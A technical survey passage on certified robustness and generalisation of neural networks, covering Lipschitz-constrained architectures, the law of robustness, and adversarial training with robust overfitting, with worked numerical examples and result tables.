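*Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) describes many of these measures as fragile, because a small change in training can change a measure greatly while barely changing the test error. Its main example is the path norm, which had the right sign throughout the table above. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a data set of clothing images. With stochastic gradient descent plus momentum, the path norm started at around 10⁵ and fell as the training set grew. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it was closer to 0.1 and did not rise or fall steadily. Reducing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 brought it back to between 10⁵ and 10⁶ for small training sets. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove this sensitivity.

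They also prove that when a network's output does not depend on the scale of its weights, a training run with a fixed learning rate and weight decay can compute the same function at every step as a run with a growing learning rate and a matching weight decay. The weights in the second run can be larger by orders of magnitude, so a measure that depends on the size of the weights can differ between two networks that make identical predictions.

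Zhang and Louis prefer a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training data. It tracks the effects of data set difficulty and training set size well, but it does not depend on how the network was trained, so we cannot use it to judge whether a spectral penalty helped.

### Whether spectral control is a cause of lower test error

There is better evidence that a spectral penalty reduces test error than that the product of the norms explains test error. Yoshida and Miyato changed the penalty deliberately, and accuracy rose by more than two points over weight decay in all three large-batch comparisons on CIFAR. Zhang and Louis reject many norms as measures, but they cite this paper and later work as showing that enforcing Lipschitz continuity often improves performance on new data. It is reasonable to treat the penalty as a cause of modest improvements in some settings,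 although the 2017 results do not show how much they vary between runs.

The second claim has little support. How the product of the layer norms correlates with the generalisation gap depends on what varies between networks. The product rises with the gap when labels become random, but it falls as the gap rises across the networks studied by Jiang and colleagues. The bounds cannot show whether the claim is true, because they allow any error rate for networks of realistic size.

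It is also unclear how the penalty works. The gains were largest with batches of 4,096, where the learning rate was also ten times higher, so part of the benefit may come from steadier optimisation, as Lin and colleagues argue for GANs. A more direct test would be to train networks with and without the penalty to the same training loss, over several seeds, and record both the test error and the ratio of norm product to margin. If the penalty reduced the error but not the ratio, the margin bounds would not explain the improvement.

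## Networks with a certified Lipschitz constant: guarantees for individual predictions

The spectral margin bounds use a network's score margins and layer norms to put an upper limit on its error rate over a whole distribution, but they are vacuous for networks of realistic size. The same two quantities give a far more useful guarantee for a single prediction, called a certified radius. The prediction provably cannot change if the input moves by less than this distance, and computing the radius takes one pass through the network.

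### From a score margin to a certified radius

Suppose a network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. Let L be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the vector of scores, with Euclidean distance for both inputs and scores. Moving the input by a distance r then moves the score vector by at most Lr. The predicted class's lead over a rival is one coordinate of that vector minus another, so it changes by at most √2 times the distance the vector moves. The predicted class therefore stays ahead of every rival as long as r is less than

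score margin / (√2 L).

The margin here is the predicted class's score minus the next highest score, whether or not the prediction is correct. If the two highest scores are 3.0 and 1.6 and L is 1, the margin is 1.4 and the radius is 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. The smallest change in the scores that closes the gap lowers the higher one by 0.7 and raises the other by 0.7, which moves the score vector by √(0.7² + 0.7²), the same distance. If distance is instead measured as the largest change in any coordinate, for both inputs and scores, the divisor √2 becomes 2.

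The derivation makes no assumptions about the training set or the data distribution, so the certificate holds for an input from a new camera as much as for one from the training source. The derivation also doesn't use the label, so the certificate can't show that the prediction is correct.

An analyst with labelled test data can nevertheless bound the robust error rate on that data. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly and certifies at a chosen radius. No adversary limited to that radius can cause an error on those examples, so the robust error rate over the test set is at most one minus the certified accuracy.

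### Why an ordinary network gets tiny radii

As the first section showed, the product of the layers' norms can be much larger than the true Lipschitz constant, and using the product shrinks the certified radius by the same factor. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, the two together leave the input unchanged and have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The product of their norms is 4, which cuts the radius in the example from 0.99 to 0.25. The effect grows with depth. For the same score margin, ten layers of norm 2 give a radius 1,024 times smaller than ten layers of norm 1.

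Even with a better estimate of L, most networks would have only small certified distances. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's true Lipschitz constant is at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), or about 103. No valid certificate can exceed the distance to the boundary, so even the exact value of L would certify at most about 0.07 for this image. A network built to have a small Lipschitz constant certified the same image to a distance of 0.24.

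### From a penalty to layers that preserve length

An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, and so does a product of orthogonal matrices. In a stack of such matrices, the product of the layers' norms therefore equals the true Lipschitz constant of the stack, since both are 1. Cisse and colleagues built Parseval networks on this idea in 2017. They added a penalty on the squared entries of WᵀW − I, where W is a layer's weight matrix and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when W is orthogonal.

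Brau and colleagues show that, with a suitable step size, one gradient step on this penalty replaces each singular value s of W with 1.5s − 0.5s³. Over four steps, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. But only a few such steps are practical after each training update, and the classification loss keeps moving the singular values away from 1. The norms therefore end up near 1, but are not guaranteed to equal it. If each of fifty layers had a norm of 1.02, the product of the norms would be about 2.7.

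Later methods build the constraint into the layer. In one, the optimiser adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and the layer applies the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is always orthogonal. For a 2 by 2 matrix, θ − θᵀ contains a single free number a, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle a. Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because this requires either a Fourier transform in every layer or a long series of repeated convolutions.

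Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, combine information from neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels by one pixel instead of using convolutions. They start from orthogonal matrices and multiply each one by a small rotation at every training step, which keeps it orthogonal except for approximation errors. Once per pass through the data, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

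They also prove that, for a single channel with wrap-around edges, a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. For example, a kernel with two neighbouring weights a and b scales a constant signal by |a + b| and an alternating signal by |a − b|, and both can equal 1 only if a or b is zero.

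The ReLU activation also leaves part of the allowed Lipschitz constant unused, because it sets negative coordinates to zero and so shortens most vectors. Hu and colleagues instead take the absolute value of some coordinates, which leaves a vector's length unchanged.

### Training for large margins

A network with L = 1 can still have margins close to zero. Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed in 2018, aims to widen them by subtracting √2 Lr from the correct class's score before computing the loss, where r is the radius that the designer wants to certify. Suppose the correct class scores 3.0 and the only other class scores 1.6, with L = 1 and r = 0.5. The subtraction lowers the correct score to about 2.29 and raises the cross-entropy loss from 0.22 to 0.41, so training pushes harder to widen the margin than it would with ordinary cross-entropy.

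Prach and Lampert later added a temperature t, dividing the scores by t before computing the loss and multiplying the loss by t afterwards. In the example, widening the margin lowers the loss at a rate of 0.33 when t is 1 but only 0.001 when t is 0.1. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on examples that are wrong or barely certified. Brau and colleagues report that a higher temperature increases certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on undisturbed inputs.

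### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced BRONet, which the larger LipNeXt networks have since outperformed. The table gives the clean and certified accuracy, in per cent, that Hu and colleagues report, with AOL (2022) included for comparison. Some networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

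| Data set and network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
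| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

These radii are small. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1 with 255 steps. Within a radius of 36/255, an adversary can change one value by 36 steps or 1,296 values by one step each. A radius of 108/255 allows a change of almost two steps in every value.

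Within those limits, the results give an informative bound on robust risk, whereas the margin bounds in the previous section could not limit even the ordinary error rate. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images. By Hoeffding's inequality, a certified accuracy of 81.7% on that many fresh images means, with 95% confidence, that the robust risk at 36/255 is at most about 0.195 under the 0–1 loss. This calculation assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the network, which is doubtful because researchers have reused the test set for years.

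Certified accuracy also depends on generalisation, although each certificate is valid regardless. Without generated images in the training set, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Adding generated images raised the larger network's certified accuracy at the same radius from 43.3% to 54.9%, because the network trained on more images classifies more new inputs correctly and with a wide margin. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training data added about 5% to certified accuracy.

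Hu and colleagues report a lead of 3 percentage points over earlier work on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255. That comparison leaves out a BRONet trained with generated images, which certified 40.7% with only 86 million parameters, so the lead over the best earlier result is 0.5 points. For a radius of 1, they trained a separate network, which certified 22.4% of the images, against 14.2% for the best earlier network of this kind in their comparison.

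A Euclidean certificate is also weak against an adversary who may change every value by a fixed amount. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves a CIFAR image by a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, four times the largest radius in the table. The BRONet paper lists methods designed for such changes. The best of them certified 35.3% of CIFAR-10 images, with a clean accuracy of 52.0% or less.

### When the computed constant is too small

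A certificate can be invalid if the program that computes it underestimates a layer's spectral norm. Power iteration, the usual way to estimate this norm, approaches the true value from below. For the earlier matrix with singular values of 3 and 0.5, the estimate after one round was 2.96. If ten layers all had the same relative error, the product of their norms would be about 12% too low and the certified radius about 14% too large. Brau and colleagues mention an alternative, Gram iteration, which avoids the problem by approaching the norm from above.

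*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) replaces the usual certification program with one that has a machine-checked proof of correctness. According to Brau and colleagues, its developers also found exploitable errors in GloRo, a widely used certifier. In one demonstration, GloRo certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than a sound certificate would allow.

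On easy data, a verified program can certify almost as many images as an unverified one. At a radius of 0.3 on MNIST, the verified program certified 95.4% of the images as correct and robust, compared with 95.7% for the best unverified result. On CIFAR-10, however, the model it certified was about 30 percentage points behind the most advanced Lipschitz-bounded networks.

### Transformers

Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the certificate does not apply to an ordinary transformer. To obtain a finite constant, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025, *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*) removed layer normalisation and divided the attention scores by the dimension d instead of √d. The new scaling makes attention 1-Lipschitz when its inputs have norm at most 1.

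They also changed the residual connections, which add each block's output to its input. With a 1-Lipschitz block, x + block(x) can double a disturbance, so twelve such connections can multiply it by 4,096. For a network of N layers, they replaced this sum with ((N − 1)/N)x + (1/N)block(x), which keeps the Lipschitz constant at 1.

The choice of optimiser affects how easily training can keep the norms small. Each step of the Muon optimiser adds an update with spectral norm at most η to a weight matrix, where η is the learning rate. Weight decay with coefficient λ first multiplies the matrix by 1 − λη. If the matrix has norm w before the step, its norm afterwards is therefore at most (1 − λη)w + η, so a norm that starts at or below 1/λ never exceeds 1/λ. The more common AdamW optimiser does not limit the spectral norm of its updates in this way.

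The largest experiment used networks with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). An unconstrained baseline predicted 39.4% of tokens correctly. A network with every layer's norm capped at 1 had a Lipschitz bound of 10 but predicted only 21.2% correctly. Its loss of 5.05 corresponds to choosing evenly among about 156 tokens, compared with about 27 for the baseline.

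With the cap raised to 16 and four times as much training text, the network matched the baseline, but its Lipschitz bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. Its true sensitivity is probably far lower, since its largest internal value on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline. A certificate must still use the proven bound, and dividing any realistic margin by 10²⁶⁴ gives a radius too small to be useful.

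*LipShiFT* (2025) presents a vision transformer based on shifts. The model certified 28.1% of Tiny ImageNet images at a radius of 36/255, with 36.2% clean accuracy. An earlier vision transformer, CertViT, had clean accuracy within 0.1 points of that but certified 2.3%. In text, replacing a word is not a small numerical change, so the work that Brau and colleagues describe certifies a number of edits instead of a distance.

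### What the constraint costs in accuracy

Béthune and colleagues argued in 2022 that a Lipschitz constraint does not by itself reduce accuracy. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) describes the main idea. For a two-class classifier, let the score be the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving an input by r changes the score by at most r, so the score is 1-Lipschitz. Its sign gives the same predictions as the original classifier. A 1-Lipschitz function can therefore represent any decision boundary, including the most accurate one.

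Dividing any L-Lipschitz network's scores by L makes the network 1-Lipschitz. Like the rescaling in the previous section, this changes neither the predictions nor the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant, so the certified radii stay the same.

If the constraint still allows the best boundary, the loss determines whether training finds it. Suppose 90% of the data are at 0.2 with label +1, and 10% are at 0 with label −1. A 1-Lipschitz score can differ by at most 0.2 between the two points. Consider the loss max(0, m − y × score), where y is the label and m the margin that the designer asks for:

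- With m = 0.1, the best scores are +0.1 and −0.1. Every prediction is right, with a certified radius of 0.1.
- With m = 1, the best scores are 1 at the common point and 0.8 at the rare one. Accuracy falls to 90%, but the correct predictions have a certified radius of 1.

Both solutions come from the same set of functions, so the difference in accuracy is due to the loss alone.

Some of the reported losses of accuracy fit this argument. When Hu and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt on ImageNet, its clean accuracy was 57.0% with a training radius of 36/255 and 41.0% with a radius of 1. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small CIFAR-10 networks with the same clean accuracy of about 45%, one with a Lipschitz bound of 7,619 and the other with a bound of 15.2. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under attack.

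The choice of loss doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy. Even at the smaller radius, LipNeXt's 57.0% is well below the 69.8% of ResNet18, the least accurate unconstrained ImageNet classifier in the table in the bounded-weights section. Although a suitable function exists, a network of a given size may not be able to represent it, and training may not find it. Researchers have proved that some 1-Lipschitz architectures can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, but according to Brau and colleagues the question is still open for functions with several outputs.

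Size and data matter in practice. On 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. The BRONet paper likewise attributes the small margins of Lipschitz-bounded networks to limited capacity.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a theoretical reason why a smooth fit may need a very large network. They consider n training examples with d input coordinates, labels between −1 and 1, and a set of functions with p adjustable parameters. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label once the input is known, which is also the lowest expected squared error that any predictor can achieve. With high probability, every function in the set whose average squared training error is at most σ² − ε has a Lipschitz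 constant of at least order

(ε/σ)√(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors.

A function with a training error below σ² has fitted some of the noise. If it has about n parameters, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √d. Keeping the constant near 1 while fitting the noise this way takes about nd parameters.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- A small change in the parameters changes the function only slightly, and the parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d.
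- The labels are noisy, so σ² is above zero. Without noise, the set might contain a smooth function that fits the data perfectly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of distributions that do. This means that a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c.

Uniform points on a sphere of radius 1 have this property. With d = 784 and c = 1, a 1-Lipschitz function differs from its mean by 0.2 or more on at most about three inputs in ten million. For L = 10, the formula's bound on the proportion of such inputs is greater than 1, so it doesn't limit how many there can be.

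The proof is easiest to follow for labels that are random +1s and −1s. For any fixed function, at least one of these two labels is 1 or more away from the function's mean. By isoperimetry, the function takes that value at a random input with probability at most about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. About half of the n examples have that label, so the chance that the function fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²). For N functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times as large, or exp(ln N − nd/L²). This is tiny unless L is at least of order √(nd/ln N). A network has infinitely many possible weight settings, but a fine grid of N settings approximates the rest, with ln N equal to p up to logarithmic factors.

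The rate is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost certainly at least 1 apart, so a function can fit every label by placing a smooth bump of the right height on each training point without the bumps interfering. This function has a Lipschitz constant of order 1 and uses n(d + 1) parameters to store the points and their labels.

#### What the law gives for real data

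MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. If we ignore constants, logarithms and the factor ε/σ, fitting noisy labels on data of this size requires a Lipschitz constant of about 28 for a model with 60,000 parameters, 2.8 with 6 million and 1 with 47 million.

These figures illustrate the formula but don't guarantee anything. In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) proves a version with explicit constants, which he did not try to optimise. For a perfect fit to purely random labels with 60,000 parameters, c = 1 and the other quantities at their most favourable values, his lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 0.03. Even without this theorem, we know that any function that fits both +1 and −1 on the unit sphere needs a constant of at least 1, because two points there are at most 2 apart. With as many parameters as examples, Peter's bound exceeds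 1 only when the inputs have more than about a million coordinates.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption, which weakens the law further. According to Peter, one of its bounds is of order ε√(n/p), without the factor √d, and another is of order εn^(1/d). For MNIST, n^(1/d) is 1.014.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments in which larger networks were more robust on MNIST, and call the comparison highly speculative. They replace the number of pixels with an effective dimension, because images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. If this dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires roughly one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still rising at three million.

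Bubeck and Sellke suggest that a good robust model for ImageNet might need 10 to 100 billion parameters. This estimate depends heavily on its assumptions of 14 million images and an effective dimension in the thousands. For the commonly used version of ImageNet, with 1.28 million images, an effective dimension of 2,000 gives about 2.6 billion parameters, while an effective dimension of 40, which they also cite, gives about 51 million. LipNeXt's two billion parameters could therefore be slightly too few or far more than enough.

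The law states only a necessary condition, so a model with enough parameters may still not fit the data smoothly. Peter cites a result that random-features models remain non-robust however many parameters they have. A learner can avoid the trade-off by stopping before the training error falls below the noise level. A network trained for certified accuracy doesn't need to fit every noisy label, so the law doesn't show that its clean accuracy must fall.

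### A version for classifiers

Rescaling a classifier's scores changes their Lipschitz constant but not the predictions. Von Berg and colleagues therefore replace that constant with class stability, the average distance from a new input to the decision boundary. Class stability also applies to classifiers with discontinuous scores, such as networks with on–off activations.

Their law applies to a finite set of two-class classifiers and isoperimetric inputs, under mild conditions on the shape of the input space and the decision regions. Let p be the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which plays the role of the number of parameters and must be at least n. Suppose every classifier in the set has an expected error of at least R*, and n is large enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier with a training error of at most R* − ε then has a class stability below the larger of

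(3K/ε)√(cp/(nd)) and √((8c/d) ln(6K/ε)),

where K is an unspecified constant. With p close to n, the stability of a classifier that fits the noise is therefore at most of order 1/√d. The proof applies isoperimetry to the signed distance to the boundary, which is 1-Lipschitz even when the classifier's own scores are not continuous.

The same property of the signed distance limits how far the theorem applies to useful classifiers. Under isoperimetry, the signed distance is within about √(c/d) of its mean for most inputs. If the average distance to the boundary is much larger than that, the signed distance has the same sign for nearly every input, so nearly every input gets the same label. With d = 784, c = 1 and a class stability of 0.5, fewer than one input in a billion gets the rarer label.

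Such a classifier can still fit noisy labels by assigning the rarer label to a tiny region around each training point that has it, but on new data it does no better than always predicting the same label. A classifier can be both highly stable and useful only if the data form separate clusters, each with its own usual label. Von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, which covers that case.

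#### Networks with continuous weights

For networks, the set of classifiers is infinite, and class stability is no longer enough. For example, if the score is w·tanh(x), where w is a single weight, changing w from slightly above zero to slightly below it flips every prediction, although the decision boundary stays at x = 0 and class stability does not change. A grid of weights therefore can't approximate all the classifiers.

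Von Berg and colleagues solve this by using the average absolute score divided by the score's Lipschitz constant. For two classes and a single score, this equals the average certified radius. Their second law limits it at nearly the same rate, √(p/(nd)), with an extra logarithmic factor that depends on the grid spacing.

As printed, this second law holds for every grid spacing, which cannot be right, because a very coarse grid makes the logarithmic factor vanish and removes p from the bound. The theorem behind the law has another term that grows with the spacing and prevents this, but the printed law omits it.

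#### Stability in trained networks

Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until the networks classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. They varied the width from 128 to 2,048 units. To estimate class stability, they attacked each input with increasing radii until the prediction changed. This can overestimate the distance to the decision boundary, because a stronger attack might find a closer point where the prediction changes.

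In the eight-layer CIFAR-10 networks, class stability and the average score divided by an estimated Lipschitz constant both increased with width, following the same trend as test accuracy. Ordinary weight norms did not follow this trend. Class stability also increased with width in convolutional networks and in MNIST networks with on–off activations, whose scores are discontinuous.

These trends are consistent with the law but do not test it closely, because the theorem only sets an upper limit on stability. For the eight-layer CIFAR-10 networks, √(p/(nd)) rises from about 0.09 at width 256 to 0.48 at width 2,048 if p is the number of weights. The limit therefore rises roughly fivefold, but stability itself need not increase. The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks reached a test accuracy of only about 50%, far below that of the certified networks in the table, so the trend may differ for more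 accurate classifiers.

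## Adversarially trained networks: low worst-case training loss and high robust risk

Certified networks limit sensitivity everywhere in the input space through the design of their layers. Adversarial training changes the training examples instead. Before each training step, an attack program searches within a radius r of every example in the batch for the input with the highest loss, and the optimiser then lowers the loss at that input. With n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the aim is to minimise

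(1/n) Σ max{loss at (xᵢ + v, yᵢ) : ‖v‖ ≤ r}.

Adversarial training aims to minimise the worst-case training loss, with a separate perturbation budget for each example. Finding the maximum loss within that budget is generally intractable for a neural network. The usual attack starts at a random point near the example and takes small steps that raise the loss, returning to the allowed ball around the example whenever a step leaves it. The attack may miss the worst input, so the error it produces on a test set is a lower bound on the robust error on that set, whereas certificates give an upper bound.

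### What a low worst-case training loss guarantees

The partition argument for large-margin classifiers applies to any network that training returns. If each cell of the partition has one label and is at most γ across, the network's expected loss is at most its worst-case training loss at radius γ plus a square-root term. The robust risk can be much higher.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and every label is +1. The ten training inputs are 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5. A classifier answers +1 except in nine slits of width 0.01, centred at 1, 2 and so on up to 9. At a radius of 0.2, its worst-case training loss is zero, because every slit is almost 0.5 away from the nearest training input. Its expected loss is 0.9%, but its robust risk is 37%, the share of new inputs that are in a slit or within 0.2 of one.

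Training at a larger radius leads to a bound on robust risk. If an adversary moves a new example by up to r, the result is within r + γ of any training input in the new example's cell. Applying the partition argument to the loss under attack therefore gives

robust risk at radius r ≤ worst-case training loss at radius r + γ + the same square-root term.

For images, this bound is vacuous. Turning training at 8/255 per value into a guarantee at 4/255 on CIFAR-10 requires cells at most 4/255 wide in each of the 3,072 colour values, which means more than 10⁵⁵⁰⁰ cells. Counting only the occupied cells doesn't help, because the natural logarithm of the total number of cells is about 12,800 and there are only 50,000 training images.

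### Robust overfitting

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 to withstand adversarial changes to every colour value. Under attack, the network classified almost all the training images correctly but only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of the test images correctly. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was around 90%, and the gap between training and test accuracy was small.

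Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked this gap during training in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255 per value, robust test error dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while robust training error kept falling. They call this robust overfitting. The table gives percentage test errors with and without an attack, for the checkpoint with the lowest robust error and for the last five passes through the data.

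| Data set and limit | Robust, best | Robust, end | Ordinary, best | Ordinary, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 per value | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100, Euclidean 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

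In four of the six rows, the ordinary error fell slightly while the robust error rose. Someone who monitored only worst-case training loss and ordinary test error would have seen both improve as the network became less robust. The ImageNet figures are noisier, with a standard deviation of about 9 points in the final robust error.

The "best" checkpoints were chosen using the test set, so their reported errors are slightly optimistic. With a smaller network on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 held-out training images to choose when to stop gave a robust error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint.

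Regularisation worked less well than early stopping. With the best-tuned penalty on the squared weights, the same small network finished training with a robust error of 55.2%. With cutout or mixup, which alter the training images, the final error was about 49%. Smoother learning-rate schedules and wider networks did not remove the overfitting, although wider networks had lower robust error. Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. With 500,000 additional images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, the best checkpoint reached 40.2%.

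Early stopping also accounted for much of the progress credited to new algorithms. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances ordinary and robust error, had a reported robust error of 43.4%. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best checkpoint, had a robust error of 42.3% against the same attack.

A gap still appears in more recent measurements. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models and seven data sets. Adversarial training improved accuracy under attack and under random disturbances, but it lowered ordinary accuracy and widened the generalisation gap. Training on random disturbances led to smaller gaps and higher ordinary accuracy, but less robustness to attacks.

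### A problem where robust learning needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues also constructed a problem in which the robust task is harder to learn than the ordinary one. The two classes are Gaussian clouds in d dimensions with means θ and −θ, where θ has length √d. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, which may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). One labelled example (x, y) is enough to learn the ordinary task, because a linear classifier with weights w = yx has an error rate of at most 1% with high probability. If an adversary may shift every coordinate by up to r, where r is between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, setting w to the average of yx over n examples is enough when n is at least of order r²√d.

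The difference comes from noise in the weights. Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every coordinate of θ is 1. With one training example, the score of a new positive example averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so errors are rare. But the absolute weights add up to about 40,700, mostly because of noise. An adversary with r = 0.5 can lower the score by half that sum, about 20,300, and cause an error on almost every example. Averaging 25 training examples reduces the sum to about 11,700 and the standard deviation to about 710. The adversary can then lower the score by only about 5,800, and almost every prediction stays correct.

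Schmidt and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this need for data, up to a logarithmic factor. They draw θ at random from a standard Gaussian. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is a vector z, and new examples from the two classes look to the learner like identically shaped clouds centred at z and −z. If no coordinate of z exceeds r in size, the adversary can move both centres to zero, which makes the classes impossible to tell apart. This shift depends only on the data and the label, not on the classifier, so every classifier has an expected robust error of at least half. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of exactly half.

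The lower limit on the number of examples becomes informative only in very high dimensions. Their formula for the expected robust error is at least

½ × P(√(n/(σ² + n)) × the largest of d standard Gaussian values ≤ r),

with the largest value measured in absolute terms. With d = 100 million, σ = 50 and r = 0.5, fifteen examples leave every algorithm with a robust error of at least 49%. With the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR image and σ = 3.7, the formula gives practically zero even for one example.

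The need for extra data also depends on the distribution. In a second problem, every coordinate is 1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern only slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to 1 or −1 undoes any shift smaller than 1, so one example is enough. A similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

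### A bound on robust risk for linear classifiers

Researchers have also bounded robust risk without assuming a particular distribution. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can match random signs attached to the training examples. For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes by at most 1 per unit of score, with probability at least 1 − δ,

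robust risk ≤ worst-case training loss + 2 × complexity under attack + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For a linear classifier, an adversary who may shift every coordinate by r lowers the score margin by r‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This reduction is the same for every example, so it helps to match random signs only to the extent that the signs don't cancel. Their average is typically about 1/√n. The attack therefore adds at most r/√n times the largest permitted ‖w‖₁. If the Euclidean norm of w is at most W, the largest ‖w‖₁ is W√d, and

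complexity under attack ≤ ordinary complexity + rW√d/√n.

Yin and colleagues prove a lower limit that matches this up to a constant factor.

Suppose that W = 2, there are 1,000 coordinates and 10,000 training examples, inputs have length at most 1, and δ = 0.05. The shift is r = 0.024, which used up the margin of the equal-weight classifier in the first section. The ordinary complexity is then at most 0.020, and the attack adds 0.015. The bound on the robust generalisation gap is 0.11, compared with 0.08 without an adversary. This bound is informative, but the worst-case training loss may already be high. The equal-weight classifier has scores of at most 2, which the adversary can lower by 1.52. Its capped hinge loss under attack, max(0, 1 − margin) limited to 1, is therefore at least 0.52 on every training example.

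If training limits ‖w‖₁ itself, the extra term no longer contains √d. With ‖w‖₁ ≤ 2 in the example, the term is only 0.0005. This doesn't help a classifier that must spread its weight over many coordinates, because its limit on ‖w‖₁ would have to be about 63, which makes the term 0.015 again.

The factor √d alone does not explain the large gap on images. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the length of an image and the ordinary complexity also grow as √d. If pixels between 0 and 1 have a root-mean-square value of 0.5, a shift of 8/255 increases the complexity by at most about 9%.

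Yin and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by training linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images, resized to 196, 784 or 3,136 pixels. The robust gap grew with the number of pixels. But they also rescaled the pixel values to keep each image's Euclidean length the same, so quadrupling the number of pixels halved their values and made the same shift in each pixel twice as large relative to its value. They also found that penalising the absolute values of the weights narrowed the robust gap for linear classifiers and a four-layer network. The plots show only the gap, which can shrink while robust risk rises.

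### Bounds for networks under attack

Yin and colleagues prove that the set of all networks whose layer norms have a product of at most P has a complexity under attack of at least order P·r√(d/n). Any bound based on this set's complexity must therefore include a term of at least that order, but the network that training returns may still have a small gap.

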